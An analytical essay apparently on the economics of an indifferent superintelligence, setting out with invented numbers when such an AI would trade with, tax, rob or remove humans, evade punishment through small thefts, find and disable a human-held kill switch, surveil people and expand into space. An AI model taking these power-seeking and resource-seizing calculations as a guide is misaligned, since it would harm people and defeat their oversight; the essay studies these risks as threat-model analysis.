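The argument fails if an AI can build as many chip factories as it likes, as Smith concedes. If more energy is all it takes to get more computing power, he writes, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings". He expects governments to prevent that, and in 2026 he added that the law should limit how much land and energy data centres use. The critical essay *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* observes that this is a political argument rather than an economic one. Smith also assumes that people own the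 AIs, and he worries that AIs could come to own themselves.

There are already a lot of chips. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of reports, includes an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million copies of a leading AI model at once, or billions of more efficient open models. Another report found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold per year since 2023. These numbers don't show that the shortage is over, because today's models can't replace a worker in most jobs and none of them can fix an electrical transformer. But they make it hard to believe that a superintelligence would be short of chips for long once it had automated their production.

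Restrepo (2025) turns Smith's idea into a formal model in *We Won't be Missed*. Suppose it takes c units of computing power to do what a worker does in an hour, and each unit could produce output worth p elsewhere in the economy. An hour of the worker's time then saves the economy c × p, which is the hourly wage in a competitive market. If c is 50 and p is $2, the worker earns $100 an hour.

As computing power grows, output grows without limit while the wage stays at c × p, so workers' share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo puts the human brain at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, and cites an estimate that the economy's total computing power could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. The brains of everyone alive today would then account for less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total. Even so, average wages in his model are higher than they were before machines could do all the work.

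Restrepo's model leaves out the resources needed to keep a worker alive, but these are easy to add. Suppose the land and energy that support the worker for an hour could instead provide u units of computing power, worth u × p. An AI should then keep the worker only if c × p is greater than u × p. The price p cancels out, so however valuable computing power becomes, an AI gains from keeping the worker only if replacing the worker takes more of it than the worker's upkeep could provide.

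Smith is right if the AI lacks the chips to use land and energy for computing, because u is then close to zero, but his critics are right if it can easily turn them into computing power. Progress in AI also tends to move both numbers in the wrong direction for people, because better programs lower c and better chips raise u.

The model also shows why an AI wouldn't leave any essential job entirely to people, even one in which they had a comparative advantage. An essential job that only people could do would hold back the whole economy, like the bearings that robots couldn't make, so Restrepo concludes that the economy will eventually automate all work essential to growth. People might be left with work that the economy can grow without, such as crafts, literature and hospitality, but an indifferent AI would have little reason to want any of these.

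### People and machines as different kinds of worker

Tabarrok (2025) answers the horse comparison in *What About The Horses?* by arguing that people and AIs aren't perfect substitutes. An AI might be a thousand times better than a person at programming but only twice as good at something else. With differences like these, adding AIs lets each side specialise, so an extra person adds more physical output than before.

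A small model, again with invented numbers, shows how much this could matter. Let M be the amount of machine work and H the number of people working. If the two are perfect substitutes, total output might be M + H, so an extra person always adds 1. If people and machines are useful in different ways, it might instead be

output = (√M + √H)²

With 100 units of machine work, adding the first person raises output from 100 to 121. With 10,000 units, adding the first person raises it from 10,000 to 10,201. A hundredfold increase in machine work therefore raises the person's contribution from 21 to 201.

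People fare much better in this case than horses did, but they still have to be worth their upkeep. Suppose the AI has enough resources for 11,000 units of machine work, and keeping one person uses the resources for 10 of those units. Its output is highest, at 12,100, when it keeps 100 people and has 10,000 units of machine work left. If it keeps nobody, its output is 11,000. With ten times the resources, it would keep 1,000 people. If machines were perfect substitutes for people, it would keep none, because each person would add 1 unit of output and use resources that could have produced 10.

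Now suppose that machines become ten times more efficient while people stay the same. The AI's resources are then enough for 110,000 units of machine work, but keeping a person means giving up 100 of those units. The best number of people falls from 100 to about 11. So in this model people do well if the AI expands faster than its machines improve, and badly if the machines improve faster. Nobody knows which would happen faster, or whether a formula like this one is realistic.

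If people and machines do differ in this way, the AI can get more human workers only by raising more humans. This reply doesn't depend on the law either, since an AI that steals everything would still want the extra output. But the AI would have reason to keep only as many people as are worth their upkeep, and that reason may not last. A superintelligence that found a human ability useful would have reason to design a machine with the same ability that needs less upkeep.

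People can also be so bad at a job that their help isn't worth having even for free. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* points out that most jobs use valuable materials, from which an AI would make a better product. If a worker saves the AI half a unit of machine time but spoils one unit of metal, v is negative. The essay adds that an AI might finish a job in less time than it would take to explain it to a person. A superintelligence could reduce these losses by giving people simple tasks that use cheap materials, but those are probably also the easiest tasks to automate.

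Some reasons for expecting human work to survive depend on having human customers. Besides comparative advantage, *What will remain for people to do* suggests that people may prefer some things to be made or done by humans, and may want a human to make certain moral decisions. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* expects labour's share of income to fall towards zero despite such preferences, though it leaves open whether wages would rise or fall. These preferences would matter to an indifferent AI only if it needed to keep its human workers happy. Tabarrok's optimism has a similar weakness, because he expects people to own the AIs and spend the proceeds on things that other people make.

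### Wages below the cost of living

In an ordinary market, people whose work is worth less than their upkeep earn too little to live on. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance that they will within 100. By AGI (artificial general intelligence), he means technology that can replace people in every kind of job, including physical work.

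He starts from a standard formula for how output depends on labour (L), capital such as machines and buildings (K), and technology (T), and then adds land (N). With exponents chosen here for illustration, it is

output = T × L^0.6 × K^0.3 × N^0.1

In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker would add to output. Barnett treats AGI as an enormous increase in labour. If labour and capital both double but land stays the same, one more worker adds about 7% less, because each worker has less land. After 30 doublings, or about a billionfold increase, the wage has fallen to an eighth of what it was.

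That is a surprisingly mild effect for such enormous growth, and technology would only need to become eight times better to cancel it. Barnett agrees that better technology might keep wages up for many years, but he thinks it must eventually run into physical limits. If productivity grew just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10¹²⁹, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, more AIs competing for the same land would keep pushing wages down.

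Before the Industrial Revolution, wages couldn't stay below the cost of living for long, because workers starved and the shortage of labour brought wages back up. AGI removes this protection. Wages can then fall to the cost of running an AI, which Barnett expects to be lower than the cost of feeding a person. Comparative advantage implies that there is always something useful for people to do, but the pay could still be too low to buy food.

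One reader of Tabarrok's post compared humans and AIs by energy use. A human body needs about 100 watts. If 10 watts could run an AI that is better than the best humans at everything, a person would have to be worth ten of these AIs to justify the energy, and in fact more, since growing food wastes most of the sunlight that falls on a field. A reader of Lermen's post wondered whether the human minimum is really fixed, since future technology might make food much cheaper or make people smaller. They found this frightening because people might have to accept such changes to afford to stay alive.

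Other economists are less sure that wages would fall. Trammell and Korinek review research on the automation of all work and conclude that wages could rise or fall, depending on whether doubling labour and capital doubles output, how important natural resources are, and which technologies improve fastest. For instance, if production without people improves much faster than the tools that people use, investors may stop paying for those tools. Trammell (2025) also stresses how little economists can conclude from theory alone, in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*.

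These doubts also apply to an indifferent AI. If wages were above the cost of living, people's work would be worth more than the resources that keep them alive. An AI that could ignore the law would then have the same reason to keep them working, though not to pay them the full wage. But it could also wait until their work was worth less than those resources. Korinek argues in *The economics of transformative AI* that no economic law requires technology to create jobs for people, and that an economy could run entirely without them.

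### Living on property instead of work

People can survive low wages if they have another source of income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse, possibly below subsistence. They also expect it to make most people much better off, because they can live on investments and other income. In the plot example, an owner who used to earn 2 units a year by working could collect almost 5 in rent.

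This reply restores the assumptions that people keep their land and energy and that the AI can't take them. It is the most generous of the replies while the law holds, since it doesn't require human work to be worth anything. But it does nothing directly for people without property, who would need welfare payments or charity. Lermen adds that the richer side could buy up land and other crucial resources until none were left for anyone else. Each sale might make the seller richer, but it could also raise the price of food for everyone.

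People who live on rent aren't being used in the sense meant here. The AI pays them because they own land it wants, and it would be better off if it could have the land without them. So an AI strong enough to ignore the courts would stop paying unless it had another reason to respect property, such as expecting to get more by taxing people for many years than by robbing them once.

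## Why a dominant AI might tax people instead of robbing them

People who expect to lose everything they make have little reason to make much. A ruler who wants their goods for years to come may therefore get more by taking a share than by taking everything. Olson (1993) used this idea in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* to explain how bandits became governments. Thompson (2026) applies it in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* to an AI that is indifferent to people but wants what they own.

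The AI in Thompson's example wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which it can buy from people or steal. He first assumes that people are strong enough to punish theft, then steadily weakens their position.

### While people can punish the AI

Suppose governments can still fine the AI, limit its electricity or cut off its internet access. The AI chooses whether to buy zinc or steal it, and people then decide whether to punish a theft. The AI gains most from an unpunished theft, less from buying, and least from a punished theft, so it steals only if it expects people not to punish it.

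Punishing the AI also harms people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theft does them 50 units of harm and a successful punishment does them 20. They will punish the theft, and the AI, knowing this, will buy the zinc. If punishment did them 80 units of harm, they would put up with the loss and the AI would steal. Thompson compares this to societies tolerating some crime because preventing all of it would be too expensive.

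The AI might also get around the threat by stealing a little at a time. If punishing the AI always does people 20 units of harm, a theft that does them 19 isn't worth punishing, and the AI could repeat it many times. People might punish small thefts anyway to discourage later ones, but the model covers only a single theft.

Punishing the AI is most realistic while people still run the power stations, so it has a reason to become too strong for anyone to punish.

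### Whether an AI would risk becoming stronger

The economist Joshua Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that a paperclip AI might choose to stay weak. In his model, anyone stronger can take everything from anyone weaker, and the paperclip AI starts with no power. Gans assumes that it can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, so to gain power it would have to switch on an AI whose goal is to gain power.

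That helper would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would want the paperclip AI's resources. If the helper took them, the paperclip AI would make no paperclips, but it can make some by staying weak. It therefore leaves the helper switched off, for much the same reason that people should hesitate to switch on a paperclip AI. It can safely use AIs that only do research, because they have no power to rob it. Since the paperclip AI can't take anything by force, it has to trade for its resources, and Gans concludes that its existence can't make people worse off.

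Gans considers two objections. The first is that the AI could give its helper the goal of handing over whatever it seizes. Gans replies that the helper could never be sure it had finished the job, so it would keep using resources to gain power instead of leaving them for the paperclip AI to make into paperclips. The second is that an AI might improve itself while keeping its original goal, without creating a separate agent. Gans leaves this question open and accepts that the danger returns if an AI can do this.

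The possibility of self-improvement seems to me a serious problem for Gans's argument. Even an AI that needed helpers might use copies of itself, which would have much less reason to rob it if they shared its goal. The argument also assumes that the helper is certain to take everything. If an AI could make a million paperclips while weak and a billion with a loyal helper, switching on the helper would produce more paperclips on average even with a 99% chance of betrayal. Gans gives an AI a reason to be careful about its helpers, but this falls well short of showing that it would stay weak. Thompson assumes that the AI can control any agents it creates, and asks what would protect people once no government can punish it.

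### Moving to a rival AI

People might still be able to leave. Suppose several equally strong AIs each control a different area and can't steal from the others' areas. If the local AI takes everything, some people move to a rival's area and take part of their zinc production with them. The local AI gets one large haul but much less afterwards. It may do better by "skimming", which means taking little enough that people stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft" because the AIs compete for people by stealing less.

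The threat to leave works only if a rival will treat people better once they arrive. AIs whose machines can produce zinc more cheaply than people can have no reason to attract human miners. Miners who leave also can't take the mine with them. An AI that controls an area could close the border, as East Germany did in 1961 after losing many of its skilled workers.

The AIs could also agree not to compete for people. Thompson recognises that people would then be no better off than under a single ruler.

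### A ruler with no rivals

Olson's theory began with a puzzle about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed people heavily, but he also fought roving bandits and defeated the army of one known as White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory seem to have preferred him to the bandits, even though he stole from them continually while the bandits soon left.

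Olson explains that a roving bandit takes whatever he finds, so people who expect him produce little. A stationary bandit keeps other thieves out and takes a regular share, which leaves people a reason to work and save. His stake in their future output, which Olson calls an encompassing interest, gives him a reason to leave them able to produce. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf.

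A ruler who taxes people instead of robbing them still takes as much as he can. Suppose people would produce 160 units a year without taxes, and each percentage point of tax reduces their output by 1.6 units. A 25% tax leaves output at 120 and raises 30. A 50% tax raises 40, even though output falls to 80. A 75% tax cuts output to 40 and raises only 30. A ruler who cares only about revenue therefore chooses 50%. He will also spend a unit on roads or policing if this raises output by at least 2 units, because he collects half of the increase.

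Thompson's model shows when an AI in this position would tax people instead of robbing them. S is what the AI gets by taking everything at once, and s is what it gets in each later period from people who have little left and no reason to produce much. T is what it gets in each period if it taxes them instead. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is the weight the AI gives to a payoff one period later relative to the same payoff now, so a more patient AI has a higher d.

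Taxing people forever is worth

T + dT + d²T + … = T / (1 − d)

Robbing them is worth S now and s in every later period, or

S + ds / (1 − d)

Multiplying both by 1 − d shows that taxing is at least as good when T ≥ (1 − d)S + ds. This is the same as

d ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

The top of the fraction is what the AI gives up today by not taking everything. The bottom is how much less it can take in later robberies after the first. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, taxing is worth at least as much as robbing when the discount factor is 60/90 (about 0.67) or higher. (S can be larger than a year's output because the AI also takes stores and equipment.) At a discount factor of 0.5, robbing is worth 110 and taxing 80, while at 0.9 robbing is worth 190 and taxing 400. The same formula applies when people can flee to a rival, with T as the income from skimming and s as what the AI still gets after some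 people have left.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough to tax people rather than rob them, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. A human ruler who expects to lose power soon is more dangerous. Olson points out that a king who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any property worth more than the tax he would collect on it that year, so his subjects have good reason to want him to live long.

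Thompson therefore warns against building AIs that care only about the near future. Some researchers have suggested this as a safety measure, since such AIs would have less reason to seek power or resist being switched off. But Thompson worries that if such an AI became powerful anyway, it would rob people rather than tax them.

He also suggests that a ruling AI might limit its own power, for example by fixing the tax rate, so that people would invest more. Olson explains that a dictator's subjects never fully believe such a promise because nobody in the country can force him to keep it. An AI would have the same problem, and people might trust it even less than a king because they understood it less well. Fear of sudden confiscation would then reduce investment, and with it the revenue that makes taxing attractive.

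Olson's theory assumes that a stationary bandit acts much like a profit-maximizing business. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) questions this assumption, giving Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. The doubt is reasonable for human dictators, but an AI that wants only paperclips would probably fit the assumption better than either of them did.

### Payment in advance

An AI with no long-term control over people has less reason to leave them anything. For instance, many AIs might have weak claims to the same zinc, each expecting only one chance to take it. Thompson argues that people could still get such an AI to trade by refusing to produce more than they need to live on.

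The idea comes from Peter Leeson's work on west central Africa in the nineteenth century. Trading caravans, often of 70 or 80 people, travelled inland to get ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. They controlled the supply of guns, so they were usually stronger than the villages they visited, and the villagers couldn't easily move away. According to Leeson (2005), villagers protected themselves by keeping very little worth stealing, so a caravan that had travelled far at great expense would gain almost nothing by attacking them.

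Traders who could rob villagers could do better by paying them for goods they would produce later. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson, 2007) argues from the accounts of about 20 European travellers that this use of credit made peaceful trade more attractive than robbery. The villagers also demanded tribute from visiting traders, which helped make up for the risk of dealing with them.

In Thompson's version, people decide how much to produce before the AI acts. If they produce a surplus, the AI steals it. If they produce only enough to live on, the AI gains more by ignoring them than by taking the little they have. It can also pay them now for zinc that they will deliver one period later. Let I be its payoff from ignoring them and E its payoff from the trade. Because the zinc comes later, the trade is worth dE today, and the AI pays in advance if dE ≥ I, or

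d ≥ I / E

If I is 15 and E is 30, the AI needs a discount factor of at least 0.5. At 0.8, the trade is worth 24, so the AI makes it. At 0.4, the trade is worth only 12, so the AI leaves people alone and they stay poor.

One strength of this argument is that it doesn't require people to organise a strike, because anyone who expects to be robbed already has a reason not to produce a surplus. If the payoffs in Thompson's paper are comparable across cases, people do better when the AI pays them for their zinc, which he presents as the bleakest case, than under taxation, where a ruling AI takes a share and gives nothing back.

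However, the model doesn't allow the AI to take its payment back after the zinc arrives. A stronger AI could easily take back gold, but not food or medicine that people had already used.

People also can't withhold things that already exist. Villagers could wait for payment before collecting ivory, but the caravans could still seize the villagers and sell them as slaves, which Leeson says remained profitable after Angola banned the slave trade in 1836. Similarly, people could stop mining zinc, but the ore would still be in the ground and sunlight would still fall on their fields. If the AI has machines that can use the ore and sunlight, it doesn't need to wait for people to produce anything.

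### When replacing people pays better

In Thompson's model, the AI can trade with people, tax them, rob them or ignore them, but it can't remove them and use their land for something else. Even after the worst robbery, people are still alive and producing a little for the AI to take. Thompson uses comparative advantage to argue that human output would be valuable to the AI, but human work can be useful in that sense and still be worth less than the land and energy people need.

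Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing people produce. He suggests that people might pay it to limit the damage it does, such as pollution, if they could agree on the terms and enforce them cheaply enough. They would have to offer something worth more to the AI than what it gained by polluting. It is hard to see what they could offer an AI that could already make everything it wanted.

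Adding the option to remove people changes the result. This extension is not in Thompson's paper, and its numbers are again invented. Suppose removing people costs the AI k = 200 once. From the next period on, machines on their land produce a = 50 per period. Removal is then worth

−k + da / (1 − d)

With the same values as before for S, T and s, the AI's choices are worth the following.

| Discount factor | Robbing people | Taxing people | Removing people |
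|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 80 | −150 |
| 0.9 | 190 | 400 | 250 |
| 0.99 | 1,090 | 4,000 | 4,750 |

An impatient AI robs people, a more patient one taxes them, and a very patient one replaces them. The change from taxing to removal comes at

d = (T + k) / (a + k)

which is 240/250, or 0.96. If the AI also took the 100 units of goods and equipment while removing people, the change would come earlier, at about 0.93.

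As with the plot of land, the AI spends resources on the removal only once but gains an extra 10 units in every later period. At a discount factor of 0.9, people contribute v = 400 over the whole future, and removing them uses up k = 200. The total of 600 exceeds the 450 that machines on their land would produce, so the keeping condition holds. At 0.99, v + k is 4,200, which is less than the 4,950 the machines would produce, so the condition fails.

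So the patience that keeps the AI from robbing people also gives it a reason to replace them if machines can make better use of their land. If each period is a year, an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 gives a payoff a century away about 37% of the weight of a payoff today. An AI planning over millions of years would be far more patient.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't escape it, and it is short-sighted. This follows in a model where the worst outcome is people losing everything they own. If the AI can also replace people, then those who can't punish or escape it are safe only if it is far-sighted and their taxes are worth more to it than what it could otherwise do with their land.

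If machines on that land could produce only 30 units per period, taxing people would be better for the AI than removing them, however patient it was. Thompson's optimism is therefore reasonable as long as people produce things the AI can't get with fewer resources another way. Until robots can run mines without human help, *a* is close to zero, and even an extremely patient AI should tax people rather than remove them.

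Patience matters more as the machines improve. If T stays at 40 and k at 200, an AI with a discount factor of 0.9 keeps taxing until machines could produce about 67 units per period on people's land, while one with a discount factor of 0.99 stops at a little over 42. People could live under a fairly stable tax system for decades and then be displaced because of a small improvement in mining robots.

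The AI's own security has a similar effect. Even an AI that cares equally about every year should give less weight to a future it may not control. If it has a 10% chance each year of losing everything to a rival, it should act as though its discount factor were 0.9, and in this example it would tax people. If the risk fell to 1%, it would remove them. Olson's subjects could sincerely wish their king a long life because nothing could replace them as taxpayers, but people whom an AI could replace might be safer if it were slightly unsure of keeping power.

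That would help only if the threat came from something other than the people being taxed. At a discount factor of 0.95, taxing people is worth 800 to the AI and removing them is worth 750. If keeping them alive adds a 1% chance each year that they overthrow the AI, taxing is worth only about 672, and removal becomes the better choice. A population that might rebel therefore has to be more useful to the AI than an obedient one to be worth keeping.

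### A settlement instead of a fight

People might also survive by making a deal with the AI, even if it had no use for their work. Matthew Barnett, who expects AI to push wages below the cost of living, thinks an AI with goals different from ours would probably negotiate with people rather than fight them. War usually leaves both sides worse off than a settlement would, so rational ones should prefer to settle. He puts the chance that a misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5%, assuming AI transforms the world this century.

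Rational sides may still go to war if they misjudge each other's strength, can't trust each other to keep an agreement, or want something they can't divide. Barnett sees no good reason to expect these problems between people and AIs. The problem of division is probably the least serious, since land and energy are easy to divide. An AI could prevent a misjudgement by demonstrating its strength, but it might have reasons to hide its strength, or be unable to demonstrate it without doing a lot of harm. People might also make bad decisions even if the AI didn't, since no single government could negotiate for all of humanity.

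I think trust is the hardest problem. An AI that keeps getting stronger can remove people more easily each year, so an agreement that suits it now may not suit it later. One possible solution is to give people a switch that would destroy some of the AI's resources if it broke the agreement. But the threat would have to remain serious as the AI grew, and a critic of Barnett's argument doubts that even all the world's nuclear weapons would be enough against an AI with computers in many places. The AI would also have a strong reason to find and disable the switch.

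A broader argument for coexistence comes from biology. Powerful species often cooperate with weaker ones, avoid them or ignore them, and greater ability makes these things easier as well as killing. People could wipe out bees, for example, but protect them because they pollinate crops. This is a fair reply to the claim that an AI would kill people simply because it could. But greater ability also lets an AI find more uses for the land people occupy, and people have driven many species to extinction by clearing land they wanted for something else.

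Even a reliable settlement might leave people very little. The critic points out that an AI has no reason to give people more than it would lose by removing them. Suppose people produce nothing the AI wants, it would lose 200 units by removing them, and machines on their land would produce 50 units a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the AI should give up at most about 22 units a year. At 0.99, it should give up only about 2, or 4% of what the land could produce. People need much more than that to live as they do now, since farms alone cover about a third of the world's land.

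## What people would cost an AI that expands into space

The land and energy that people use are a tiny part of what an AI can get once it builds in space. Some optimists conclude that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is so big. Whether that follows depends on what the AI would do in space and what it would lose by sparing people.

### From Mercury to other galaxies

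The most detailed plan for such an expansion is in *Eternity in six hours*, by Armstrong and Sandberg (2013). They argued that a civilisation able to travel between stars could also travel between galaxies, which makes it more puzzling that no aliens have arrived here. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything that exists in nature and automate any task.

Their plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to dig up material and throw it into space, where factories turn half of it into solar collectors. Each batch takes five years. The new collectors orbit the Sun and beam energy back to Mercury, so the next batch is larger. The result is a Dyson swarm, a set of orbiting collectors that captures much or all of the Sun's light. Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, most of it in the last four years. People on Earth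 would therefore have nearly normal sunlight for decades and then lose it quickly.

Heat looks like a serious problem for this timetable, but the paper mentions only the difficulty of cooling Mercury's core. Pulling the planet apart takes at least 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and the paper's assumptions imply using about ten times that. If 1% of that larger amount stayed on Mercury as heat during the last four years, the surface would have to reach roughly 4,000 °C to radiate it away. (This calculation is not in the paper.) But a swarm needs only a small part of the planet. Armstrong and Sandberg think the most likely collector is a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a stiffer frame, and enough iron film to surround the Sun would use only about a thousandth of Mercury's mass. Building the swarm in a few decades therefore seems possible, though dismantling the whole planet may take longer.

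The AI could then use the swarm's power to launch self-copying probes. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that the self-copying part of each probe might weigh 30 grams, including its AI and arms. They compare it to an acorn, which can weigh a gram and grows into a tree that makes more acorns. Each probe also needs a rocket to slow down at its destination. A probe that used fusion rockets and travelled at 80% of the speed of light would weigh 15 tonnes at launch. Sending two to each of 762 million galaxies would take six hours of the swarm's output. On arrival, the probes would land on asteroids or planets, build new swarms and send out more probes, reaching nearly every star in two or three generations.

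Nobody has built anything like a 30-gram replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg's upper limit is a 500-tonne design from 1980, which would raise the six hours to 11,400 years. They consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest part of the plan. If large dust grains were ten times as common as they assume, probes would have trouble getting beyond the nearest galaxies. But an AI that plans over billions of years could use much slower and heavier probes.

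### What a crew could add

Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a ship with several couples, life support and a factory would also count as a self-copying probe. They expect it to weigh thousands of tonnes and accelerate slowly, and its crew to have social problems. Sending 5,000-tonne ships to the same galaxies would take about 114,000 years of the swarm's output.

Most of the resources would go into slowing down. A fusion rocket arriving at 80% of the speed of light needs a launch mass of about 450 tonnes for every kilogram it delivers. A 70-kilogram person, without food or air, would require a launch mass of about 32,000 tonnes.

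The trip would also take a very long time. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so getting there would take over three million years by Earth's clocks. Time passes more slowly on board at such speeds, but the trip would still last nearly two million years for the crew, or about 75,000 human generations. The AI could avoid needing those generations by freezing the crew, but nobody knows how to revive a frozen person. A crew could survive a trip to the nearest stars, which would take a few years at this speed, but it would still have to be useful enough to justify its weight.

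An uncrewed probe already has to carry machines that can turn an asteroid into an entire industry, and these could presumably repair the ship too. A crew might also make repairs or deal with surprises, but it could mutiny in a place where the AI had no other forces.

An AI that wanted people at its destination could send information instead of living people. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a gram of diamond could hold all the world's data and a record of the brain connections of everyone in Britain. Growing people from such records would require technology that doesn't exist yet, as would the probe. Human technicians might still help to build the first launchers on Earth. After that, it is hard to think of any work that an indifferent AI would take living people along to do.

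### The price of sunlight

Any people who survived would therefore probably stay on Earth or near it. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or 2 parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Growing their food takes many times more power, but even a hundred times as much would be a negligible share of the Sun's output.

An AI would give up more by leaving the Earth as it is, because most of the planet's sunlight falls on oceans, deserts and clouds. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares asking an AI for that light to asking Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion, for $77.

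A swarm of collectors surrounding the Sun might not freeze the Earth, but it would kill the crops. The collectors would eventually have to give off nearly all the energy they captured as heat. If they radiated it evenly in all directions, the Earth would still receive about as much energy as now, but as infrared light, which plants can't grow in.

The AI could prevent this by leaving a gap in the swarm. According to an online estimate from 2026, a permanently open ring wide enough to light the Earth all year would reduce the swarm's output by 4 parts in 10⁵. The estimate treats the Sun as a point, which makes the ring far too narrow. The Sun is more than a hundred times as wide as the Earth, and light reaches the Earth from its whole face.

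The correction is this report's own calculation and isn't part of the estimate. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, the light on its way to Earth fills a beam about 860,000 kilometres wide. A ring around a sphere covers a share of its surface equal to the ring's width divided by the sphere's diameter. The sphere here is about 116 million kilometres across, so a ring as wide as the beam would cover roughly 0.7% of it and let out the same share of the Sun's light. The narrower ring would give the Earth less than 1% of its normal sunlight.

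Collectors in ordinary orbits also couldn't leave a ring permanently empty, because every such orbit around the Sun either lies in the plane of the Earth's orbit or crosses it twice. But they could turn edge-on as they passed through the ring. If they did so only when they were between the Sun and the Earth, the gap would follow the Earth around, and the AI would lose much less sunlight than with a full ring. It would lose even less if it captured all the light and used mirrors to send the Earth its usual share.

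| What the AI provides | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Power for eight billion bodies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | Less than a cent |
| The Earth's usual sunlight, sent by mirrors | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| A gap that follows the Earth | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | $2.3 million |
| A ring open all year | 7 × 10⁻³ | $1.3 billion |

Yudkowsky's $77 is therefore about right for an AI that uses mirrors, not counting the resources needed to make and aim them. An AI with some reason to keep the Earth in sunlight would probably use mirrors, since an open ring would waste about 16 million times as much light as the Earth receives.

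### Heat and fuel on Earth

Before it has a swarm, an AI might want to build as much industry as possible on Earth. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. If industry gave off 1% as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, the planet would warm by about 0.7 °C, not counting greenhouse gases. That much heat is about 65 times humanity's present energy use, so if industry doubled every year, as Forethought thinks robot factories might, it would reach this level in six years. About three years later, the warming would be 7 °C.

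Machines could keep working on a much hotter planet. By the same rough calculation, the Earth could shed about 180 times as much industrial heat at 100 °C as at 0.7 °C of warming. To keep the planet fit for people, an AI might therefore have to give up seven or eight doublings of its industry on Earth. That would be a much larger share of its resources at that stage than the sunlight it gives up for people would be later. It could reduce the loss by moving its industry into space early, since the plan for Mercury can start small.

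Living things are also fuel. Nate Soares recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls on it in a day, though he says he hasn't checked the figure for years. The figure seems about right for land. All the living things on Earth contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them would release about as much energy as humanity uses in 35 years at the current rate.

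That energy might be worth having for an AI still confined to Earth, if the fuel gave more energy than it took to gather and burn. For an AI with a Dyson swarm, it equals about 50 microseconds of the Sun's output. But Soares argues that a little extra energy early on could speed up the AI's expansion and let it reach more galaxies.

### What a delay would cost

The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so galaxies are constantly moving beyond the reach of even a probe travelling at the speed of light. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the part still within reach the affectable universe. He gives it a radius of 16.5 billion light years and says it contains less than 5% of the galaxies people can now observe. Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already too far away, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025). These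 limits depend on the expansion continuing to accelerate, which Ord doesn't regard as settled.

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, estimates that each year of waiting loses only about one part in five billion of the affectable universe. But it contains about 10²¹ stars, so this is 200 billion stars a year, or about 6,000 every second. An AI that wanted as many stars as possible would lose more by starting one second late than by giving up the Sun.

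Such an AI should therefore care much more about whether people slow it down than about how much light they use. Sending the Earth its usual sunlight would lengthen a six-hour launch by about ten microseconds, while holding back industry to keep the Earth cool might delay the launch by years. However, the delay matters only to an extremely patient AI, because the stars it would lose are billions of years' travel away. An AI with a yearly discount factor of 0.99 would ignore them and care more about nearby energy.

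Patience also makes safety more important than speed. Bostrom argued in 2003 that reducing the risk of a permanent catastrophe for humanity by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. To an AI with similar priorities, even a small danger from people could outweigh all their other disadvantages.

### The danger of a rival

The worst thing people could do to such an AI is build another superintelligence with different goals. Soares argues that an AI would find it easier to get rid of people than to secure everything it builds against whatever they built next.

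At Ord's rate of loss, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything to a rival is as bad as a five-year delay. An AI can't easily be that sure of anything, so *r*, the danger that people pose, could be much larger than *a*, the value of what they occupy.

One reader of Soares's argument objected that a superintelligence should worry more about its own successors than about any superintelligence people might build, because it is much better at building them. It probably should, but it can stop its own research whenever it likes, while it would have to make people stop theirs.

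An AI could also do that without killing people. If it controlled the chip factories and watched for attempts to build new ones, it could let people keep simpler technology. Watching one planet would take very little of a Dyson swarm's output. The AI would have to trust its surveillance to work for a very long time, but attacking people could also go wrong. If an attack had a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the AI, it would be worth postponing the attack for up to five years to remove that chance. While people still run the AI's power stations, attacking them could easily be riskier than relying on surveillance.

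Launching the probes wouldn't end the danger. If we ignore the expansion of space, a probe takes 1.25 billion years to travel a billion light years at 80% of the speed of light, and about 1.01 billion years at 99%. A rival with faster probes could leave more than 200 million years later and still arrive first. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a dominant group might send "police probes" across the universe to stop others from escaping its control. An AI could do the same, or just make sure that nobody on Earth could launch anything.

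### What a tiny price proves

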